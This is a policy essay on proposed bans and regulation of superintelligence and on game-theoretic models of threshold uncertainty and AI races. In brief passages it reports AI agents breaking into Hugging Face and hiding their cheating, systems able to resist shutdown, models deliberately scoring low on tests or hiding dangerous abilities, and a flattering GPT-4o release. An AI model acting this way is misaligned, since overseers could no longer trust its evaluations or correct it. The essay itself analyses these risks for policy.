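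The difference between a ban and a warning sign matters because current systems already show all three precursors to some degree. OpenAI treats Astra as able to help novices make known biological weapons because it can't rule this out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. Programming agents can edit the software that runs them, and any chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive people. The precursors are a reasonable list of things for inspectors to look for, but a ban on every system with one of them would cover far more than the ban on superintelligence.

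The early announcements were also unclear about how the bill would treat systems that can resist being switched off. MeriTalk described the bill as prohibiting systems that could subvert shutdown commands, while according to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. Removal is a much milder consequence because the developer could keep the rest of the model, but it depends on someone knowing how to remove the ability reliably.

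Casar also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. The research that Claude leads at Anthropic under human supervision would presumably remain legal, and might remain so even if Claude led 95 per cent of the company's research and a few people kept approving the results.

The pause is simpler. According to Stan, it would start at once and cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

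The pause uses the same threshold as the EU's AI Act, but an American developer that exceeds it would have to stop, while a European one takes on extra duties. The pause would cover a new model like the largest Llama 3.1, which nobody thinks can overthrow a government, but not one like DeepSeek V3.

The pause might last too long for many false alarms to be acceptable. The condition for ending it is also a trigger, and "fully staffed" is a poor one because government departments nearly always have vacancies. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate took three years to confirm a director. A senator could prolong the pause by blocking a nomination, and a president could end it sooner by appointing people quickly and having them issue minimal rules.

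### Four other ways to write the definition

Other proposals define superintelligence differently, and some rely little on the definition. The proposals also differ in what they restrict. A rule can restrict an input, such as the computing power used in training, or a capability that testers can look for in a finished system. It can also forbid an outcome, such as humanity's loss of control, which people can confirm only when it happens.

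Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. Their bill defines a superintelligence as an AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. An AI also counts if somebody could easily modify it to meet all three conditions. The early Sanders-Casar summary used much of the same language but left out the conditions about autonomy and control, which is one reason it was so broad.

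Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would regulate superintelligence rather than ban it. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, developers of systems trained with large amounts of computing would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that the energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Officials would use the bill's definition mainly to know what to watch for, so its vagueness does little harm. A disputed case would be discussed in a report to Congress and would not lead to a prison sentence.

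The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

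This is a ban on a capability, with a very high threshold. A system that beat every living person at 80 per cent of cognitive tasks would remain legal. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The condition for lifting the ban is also awkward, because scientists would have to agree on the safety of something that nobody was allowed to build. But a public statement doesn't have to work as a statute. Its signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and they might not have agreed on a technical definition.

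Sanders had already turned that call into a bill that does not rely on a definition of superintelligence. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop companies building new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. It restricts a very general input, since a data centre can run a hospital's image-recognition software as well as train a dangerous model.

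Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to the second test in the Sanders-Casar bill. The treaty restricts the computing power used to build AI, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a model meets this definition. It would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require monitoring of training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Countries would also have to track any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

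At the chip prices used earlier, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so this ban would reach far beyond the largest companies. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the limit. The researchers chose a low number because they think nobody knows how much computing superintelligence requires, and they would rather stop many harmless projects than miss one that kills everyone.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more graduated scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger lies in combining the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable in its field but neither general nor autonomous. An AI strong in one property would face light rules, one strong in two would face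 heavier rules, and one strong in all three would need a regulator's approval before training and deployment.

Aguirre's outright ban, however, depends on computing power. It would apply to systems that use more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second when running, until countries agreed to lift it. The second figure is about 250,000 H100s at the working speed assumed earlier. This second limit restricts how fast a system can run and how many copies can work together, which a training threshold cannot do. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as "strong" autonomy, but a mistake would usually put a system under the wrong safety rules rather than make it illegal.

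| Proposal | How it describes superintelligence | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar | Exceeds people in most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity | Capabilities permanently, and an input during the pause |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Autonomous, at least human-level in most domains, and potentially able to escape control | Deployment without testing, with an input deciding who must take part |
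| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task | A capability |
| Draft treaty | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Inputs |
| Aguirre | Treats it as a further step beyond AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence | Inputs above a cap, with capabilities deciding the rules below it |

### Too late or too broad

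The proposals that describe the danger most directly are the hardest to apply in time. Developers measure what a model can do during or after training, so if building a superintelligence is the crime, a developer may have committed it before a test shows that. And if each new model is much better than the last, a developer may go straight from a clearly legal system to a clearly illegal one.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping when it nears the banned level. They can also predict a large model's scores from those of smaller ones. These methods work best for abilities that improve smoothly and have good tests. Nobody has a good test for the ability to disempower humanity. A model that deliberately scored low would also be especially dangerous here, because officials would be relying on its score to prevent that kind of deception.

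An input ban avoids most of this, since a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts. But the ban applies equally to dangerous and useful projects of the same size. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took just over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its makers would have broken the draft treaty's general limit, although the model has no prospect of outsmarting people. The treaty lets an international agency make exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars. Someone then has to judge what each exempt system can do, so capability still has to be measured, though less urgently.

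It makes sense to use computing power as the first filter and capability tests to decide which projects may continue. The later stage of the Sanders-Casar bill, which uses charters, could work this way if the department wrote its rules accordingly. An impatient department could still approve a dangerous system, but it would make the uncertain judgment before training, when an overly cautious decision wastes time and money and an overly lenient one can still be corrected.

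### Can a vague ban send people to prison?

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires criminal laws to give ordinary people fair notice of what the laws prohibit. Courts can strike down a law if people have to guess what it means, or if police and prosecutors can apply it as they please. Phrases such as "most domains" are open to this objection, and the 20-year sentence makes the objection more serious.

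In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime, estimate how risky it was and decide whether that was risky enough. The disempowerment test might be worse, because jurors would have to imagine an attack that had never happened and guess whether it would have succeeded against the entire world.

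The first test in the Sanders-Casar bill is easier to defend. In *Johnson*, the Court spared laws that apply a loose standard to what a defendant actually did, and jurors could at least examine a real model's results. Drafters can also point to vague criminal laws that courts have upheld. Price-fixers go to prison under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans restraints of trade in very general terms. Under another federal law, people who sell chemicals "substantially similar" to certain illegal drugs can get up to 20 years in prison.

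The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the drug law in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), partly because prosecutors must prove that the seller knew what he was selling. A similar requirement would protect an engineer who believed she was working on an ordinary model. It would also protect a company that avoided finding out what it was building, so a drafter would have to add a duty to test.

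The new department could also publish a list of domains, name the tests and give developers binding answers in advance. Congress already lets officials add drugs to the list of banned substances, which shows that a statute doesn't have to contain every detail of a crime. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports their case that the danger is serious, but it helps less with wording the ban, because nuclear law can refer to plutonium and enriched uranium, which a laboratory can identify.

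Even with a clear definition, violations would be hard to prove. A prosecutor must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, but evidence about a new model often falls far short of that standard, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol did. Criminal courts are supposed to let some violations go unpunished to avoid convicting the innocent, while a safety rule for superintelligence is supposed to accept some false alarms to avoid missing a system that crosses the threshold.

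Drafters can avoid much of this problem by changing the offence. They could make it a crime to train a model with more than a stated number of operations without a charter. That offence is easy to define and fairly easy to prove, and jurors wouldn't have to decide what intelligence is. The department could apply a lower standard of proof when deciding whether to grant a charter, and applicants could appeal to a court. Developers would then face prison for evading the charter system rather than for misjudging a model.

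The bill's penalties for attempts might also help. In American criminal law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, but not success, so prosecutors could act against people trying to build superintelligence before they succeeded. The intention would sometimes be easy to show, since companies have put the word "superintelligence" in their mission statements, and Safe Superintelligence has it in its name. Companies would presumably stop using the word this way if the bill passed, which would make intention harder to prove.

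### When the government calls everything superintelligence

In the United States, the word "superintelligence" may soon be poor evidence of a system's capabilities. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order directs federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake".

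Under the order, "Super Intelligence" ("SI") for now includes everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that suggests films therefore counts as SI. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants.

That leaves companies with two sets of terms. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, considers this a problem for people who run compliance programmes, even though their legal duties are the same. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which might be about ChatGPT or about a hypothetical system smarter than anyone. The Sanders-Casar ban would have its own definition, so the order wouldn't directly affect what the ban covered.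 But a contractor's promise to "develop SI for the federal government" would be useless as proof that the contractor intended to break the ban.

The order also requires Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, to propose a statutory definition of SI, including possible changes to the definition of AI. The proposal is due by 28 November 2026, and none had appeared by early October. Kratsios could keep the old definition under a new name or choose a narrower one that excludes film recommendations. If Congress adopted the first option and later passed the Sanders-Casar bill, one federal statute would promote "super intelligence" and another would punish "artificial superintelligence" with 20 years in prison.

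## Does uncertainty about a threshold undermine agreements to stay below it?

No world authority can force countries to obey a treaty on AI, so the treaty lasts only as long as each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate change. Countries fear causing irreversible damage, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but nobody knows how much warming that would take.

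Ordinary pollution is a prisoners' dilemma. Each country saves money by polluting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cut back. A dangerous threshold can change this. Suppose ten countries have together cut emissions by just enough to keep an ice sheet from collapsing. A country that cheats would now cause the collapse, and the damage it suffered would outweigh what it saved by polluting. Barrett (2013) writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The countries still need to coordinate, because a country that expects the others to do nothing can't prevent the collapse alone and has no reason to try. But once each country expects the others to cut emissions, it wants to do so as well.

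### Ten players and 150 poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this theory in a game with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in 40 groups of ten and were not told that the game was about the climate. Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20, so that nobody could go home in debt. The players first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves, and then decided, once, how many chips to buy.

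A fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone buys that many, each player finishes with €12.50. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each saves €6 but triggers the loss, and finishes with €2.75. So a selfish player who trusts the others to buy their share will also buy 15.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each:

| What the players knew | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
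|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when the size of the damage was uncertain, but every group suffered the damage when the threshold's location was uncertain. Only four of the 20 groups in the last two rows bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding it. That chance was at most 20 per cent, and all four lost when a computerised spinning wheel decided the outcome.

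The difference comes from the prices. Even if the loss turns out to be only €10, a player who cheats on a known threshold of 150 gains just €5.25, so cheating always leaves that player worse off. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more €1 chip improves the group's chances of avoiding the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the usual 5 cents, so the buyer pays €1 for something worth 20 cents. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. The game is therefore a prisoners' dilemma again, because the group wants every chip bought but no selfish player wants to buy one.

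Players proposed higher targets when they didn't know the threshold, about 167 chips on average compared with about 150 when they did. They then bought about half as many chips as they had proposed. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer. Many players said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

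When the threshold is known, an agreement can work because everyone's contribution is essential, but this also means that one person can make it fail. In each of the two groups that failed with the threshold fixed at 150, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

### How much certainty is enough?

Cooperation might recover if better science narrowed the range. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow the range would have to be. A €1 chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return, and it reduces their expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. The chip is therefore worth buying only if the range is narrower than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

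| Range for the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row all had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made people more honest but saved no groups, while narrowing it to ten saved several, which is close to what the theory predicts. The results for the fixed threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups, and the evidence for a sharp dividing line consists of ten groups on each side of it.

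Real negotiators meet repeatedly and learn from each round. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore had 40 groups of six play a ten-round game. Each player started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If a group's fund finished below the threshold, its players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

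| What the group knew | Average paid in | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty did harm again, but much less than in Magdeburg, where contributions had halved. The chances of escape differed partly because of the games' design. When the range begins at zero, every dollar improves the chance of escape, whereas in the 2012 game the first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the loss. Only the narrow warning raised contributions significantly, and with ten groups in each version, its effect on the chance of escape could have been luck. Players given the narrow warning could have made themselves completely safe by paying about $2 more each, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough to be safe.

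Fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast behaved differently in an experiment by Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), reported in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*. The 256 fishers, in groups of four, were paid for each fish they took from a shared imaginary stock. In some groups, a climate event might slow the stock's recovery whenever it fell below 28 fish. Fishers facing this danger took fewer fish, and cooperation did not break down, even when they didn't know the odds of the event. Rocha and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty matters more for policy than locating tipping points precisely. Their experiment can't really show this, because the fishers always knew that the danger began below 28 fish and were unsure only whether the event would happen. The result fits the theory fairly well, and it may also have helped that the fishers could talk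 to each other and made their living from a shared resource.

For AI, nobody can state a reliable range. Researchers disagree about how much this extra uncertainty matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes experiments in which groups did better when they knew the odds of each possible threshold, and others that found no significant effect. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that were given a range. An uncertain threshold can still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which people contributed more to avoid an uncertain threshold than they did when there was no threshold.

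### An illustrative model

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a single developer gains 5 from each unit of progress, but loses 100 and the game ends if it crosses a threshold. The developer knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a certain range ahead.

If the range is 10 units wide, the first unit has a one in ten chance of crossing the threshold. The expected loss is 10, twice the gain of 5, so the developer stops at the start. If the range is 40 units wide, the first unit's expected loss is only 2.5, and the developer goes ahead. Each unit completed safely rules out part of the range and makes the next one riskier. When 20 units remain, the next unit's expected loss equals the gain, and the developer stops. This plan covers half the range, so it has a 50 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. The developer can rationally accept that risk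 because the plan earns it 25 on average.

In a version with several developers, each keeps its own gains but all share the loss equally. Their progress adds up towards the same threshold, as emissions do.

| Developers | Each one's share of the loss | They stop when this much of the range remains | Chance of crossing, 10-unit range | Chance of crossing, 40-unit range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 units | 0% | 50% |
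| 2 | 50 | 10 units | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 25 | 5 units | 50% | 87.5% |

If the four developers knew exactly where the threshold was, none of them would cross it, because the developer that added the fatal unit would gain 5 and lose 25. They cross it only because each unit probably isn't the fatal one.

For a disaster that kills everyone, it may make more sense to assume that each of the four developers loses the full 100 instead of a share of it. Each then stops where a single developer would, with 20 units left and a 50 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold. But the group stands to lose 400, so the first unit in a 40-unit range carries an expected group loss of 10, and the four should never have started.

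### Racing to the precipice

In this model nobody minds if a rival gets ahead, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) teams may mind a great deal. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

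Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. What the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ* / (*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

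In all three cases, safety can't go above 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, knowledge of capabilities turns a safe race into a very dangerous one. A team that knows nothing about its position expects to gain too little from reducing its precautions, but a leader that sees a rival close behind will reduce them to stay ahead. With five teams, the race is already so dangerous that this knowledge hardly matters.

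More information can also reduce the danger. If *μ* and *e* are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability have a 78 per cent chance of disaster, and telling them each other's capabilities lowers it to 67 per cent. The chance is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues admit that it seems odd for a team not to know its own capability, but they argue that this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. It is less true of companies that now publish benchmark scores with every new model.

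*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. In the experiment, participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a narrow lead is the main problem when all capabilities are public. Both results suggest that a published ranking can make a race less safe.

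### When it helps to see a rival

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come close to concluding that AI companies should let each other see their progress. In their model, two rival firms can react to each other, and each chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than AI advances at full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

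Suppose two equally advanced firms are exactly at the safety threshold. They can race, or they can advance together only as fast as safety does. If racing would increase their profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, keeping pace with safety would increase them by 5 per cent. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. If it adds more, both firms earn more by slowing down together, even if they care only about their own profits.

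Slowing down can pay without being what the firms do. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race if the risk is low and don't both race forever if it is high. In between, either kind of behaviour can sustain itself, so each firm's expectations about the other matter. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but even when safety advances almost as fast as development can, a racing equilibrium remains possible. (They assume that the pace of safety research doesn't depend on the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research and draws people away from it, which would make restraint harder still.)

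Restraint also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. If a firm can develop a better model internally and reveal it only after a delay, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once how much safety to give up and can't react to its rivals, so information about a rival can only affect that choice. Firms that can react can also use such information to detect cheating and respond to it. When there is an agreement to enforce, secrecy about rivals' progress is therefore probably more dangerous than openness. Without an agreement or any prospect of one, the paper's warning that information about rivals can increase the danger still applies.

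Neither model deals with uncertainty about where the danger begins. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* always know where the safety threshold is, and *Racing to the Precipice* has no threshold, since every cut in safety adds a known amount of risk. When an agency publishes its companies' test scores, rivals learn how they compare, but they may not learn how close any of them is to disaster.

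### When nobody notices the crossing

Knowing whether someone has already crossed the threshold is another problem. In the poker-chip games, the loss followed automatically, and in the illustrative model, the developer knew immediately whether it had crossed the threshold. With AI, a dangerous ability might go undetected for months because testers missed it or the AI system hid it.

In the illustrative model, the developer goes much further if the damage from crossing the threshold appears only after it has finished. It then learns nothing from an uneventful step, including that the remaining range has shrunk. With a 40-unit range, each unit still seems to carry an expected loss of 2.5 and a gain of 5. The developer therefore goes through all 40, gaining 200 but with a certain loss of 100. With immediate feedback, it would have stopped halfway.

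Detecting a crossing is useful only if there is still time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model there often is time, because the danger lasts only while capabilities remain above the safety threshold. A firm that learns it has crossed the threshold can pause until safety catches up, though it faces some risk of disaster until then. If disaster instead happens at the moment of crossing, detecting the crossing cannot prevent it.

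### A prize on the far side

The players in Magdeburg had nothing to gain from the catastrophe itself. But some companies and governments expect enormous benefits from very advanced AI, perhaps including military supremacy, so they might want to reach the threshold that others are trying to stay below.

For example, suppose crossing the threshold brings either a disaster, with a loss of 100, or a prize, with a gain of 300. A developer that thinks the chance of disaster is below 75 per cent expects to gain by crossing. Learning exactly where the threshold is would no longer deter that developer, and might even show it how much further it had to go.

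*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how confident of winning a race a country would have to be before it broke an agreement. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, then with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe the country needs about a 74 per cent chance of winning (1 / (1.5 × 0.9)). If winning is worth 2.5, a 44 per cent chance is enough. So a stable agreement may collapse if a company announces a breakthrough that makes winning seem more valuable, even if estimates of the danger haven't changed.

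Doubt about the prize can have the opposite effect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The model has four possible outcomes:

- Both states fear catastrophe enough to pause.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
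- The leader pauses, and the state behind it races to catch up.

They find that states are more willing to pause when they aren't sure whether anyone can build superintelligence, since neither side can count on winning. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, by contrast, uncertainty about where a danger lies weakens restraint. A government told that nobody knows how far away superintelligence is could reasonably treat that as a reason to pause or a reason to continue.

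The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its writers, including Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Its main conclusion, that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, depends on how bad the state believes a loss of control would be. The paper cites open letters and opinion polls as signs that this fear is growing, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do in a crisis.

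### Disagreement about the danger itself

Everyone in the Magdeburg games knew that there was a threshold and had the same information about it. AI developers don't agree that there is a catastrophe to avoid, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists a related limitation, which is that its model of the race assumes both sides learn about safety at the same rate. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to want to win.

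In the earlier example, the 10-unit range stops a developer that is sure the threshold exists. A sceptic who thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it exists puts the expected loss from the first unit at 2 and goes ahead. Each safe step narrows the range where the threshold could be, which raises the risk of the next step, but it also makes the sceptic more doubtful that there is a threshold, which largely offsets that increase. Even at the last unit the expected loss is only about 2.5, so the sceptic keeps going and is certain to cross the threshold if it exists.

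This is worse than the failure in Magdeburg, because narrowing the range doesn't help much. The sceptic would stop at the start only if the range were narrower than four units. One player who doesn't cooperate can be enough to make a group fail, as happened in the two groups that failed with a known threshold.

### Replacing an unknown threshold with a known one

When fear of a threshold is too weak to hold an agreement together, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries write penalties into the agreement rather than wait for better science. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a model. It restricted members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too.

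An AI treaty could do something similar with a limit on training compute, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody knows whether AI becomes dangerous anywhere near that amount, but every party would know what the limit was. If exceeding it meant losing access to advanced chips, even a country that doubted the danger would have a reason to comply.

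The penalty would have to be large and fairly certain, because a country that trained a model with twice the permitted compute would most likely get a slightly better model and suffer no harm. The other parties would have to notice the violation and impose the penalty, even though no disaster had occurred and imposing it would probably hurt them somewhat.

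## Does an undefined finish line make the AI race more dangerous?

Without an enforceable treaty, each government has to guess how close its rivals are to AGI, even though there is no agreed definition of AGI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks this guessing is the most dangerous part of the race. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She concludes that reaching AGI faster could make war less likely.

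### The case for hurrying

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. If neither can tell whether the other's new weapons are for attack or defence, each assumes the worst and arms itself. AI makes a rival's intentions harder to judge, because governments can use satellites to count missiles but not to inspect a company's code. Kreps calls the years before AGI the "pre-AGI zone". The longer this period lasts, the more chances a government has to misjudge a rival's abilities or intentions.

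She also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and rivals that distrusted each other might still come to share the same forecasts. She imagines governments and companies building their own systems, with common rules for testing them and reporting the results, rather than one system under the United Nations.

Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the United States had the bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union had it by 1949. These crises came after the weapon arrived, so they are poor evidence that waiting for a technology is more dangerous than having it. They are better evidence about the danger of uncertainty. American politicians in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet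 Union's favour. Satellite photographs largely disproved it in 1961, which building American missiles faster would not have done, though the Cuban crisis still followed a year later.

A faster race also shortens the dangerous, ambiguous period only if people can tell when that period has ended. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, no foreign government learned from that claim what GPT-6 Astra could do to it. Kreps herself considers the lack of a definition part of the problem. In 2025 she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, using a demanding definition that includes autonomous planning in many fields. A government with a lower standard might think the dangerous period was already over.

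Most of the benefit Kreps describes depends on another assumption, that rivals can see each other's test results, training scale and other signs of progress. A slow race with the same openness would give everyone more time to understand the same information. Kreps admits that a state may lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival hides, and that China might prefer secrecy. Many of the largest developers have already stopped publishing their training compute.

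In another paper in the collection, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, casts doubt on the shared forecasts. He argues that even superintelligence could not predict whether the United States and China would be at war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too much information that nobody has. There is also no record of similar wars to check its forecasts against. Kreps acknowledges that shared systems could spread mistaken assumptions, and two governments might be worse off trusting the same bad forecast than arguing about it.

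### The case against

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in the same collection that the speed itself is the danger. Whoever is first gains so much that companies skimp on safety, and armed forces will feel the same pressure. One result could be a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other faster than commanders can follow, much as trading programs reacted to one another in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. A state could also launch a preventive attack because it believes a rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

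Brundage gives some evidence that AI companies have cut corners. By 2025, outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a model before its release, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did.

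Shorter tests could also mean that the testers had become more efficient. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation, but points out that companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. His evidence is mostly about companies, and even they do not always put competition first. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 while Anthropic was a close competitor. Brundage also expected AI to be superhuman at nearly all programming and mathematics by the end of 2025, which did not happen by then. His larger forecast, that computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply by the end of 2027, has more than a year to run.

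Brundage avoids relying on "AGI" because people use it to mean many different things. In his view, the danger grows with each more capable system, so a better definition of the finish line would not remove it. He wants common safety standards, inspections to check that everyone follows them, and penalties such as losing access to advanced chips.

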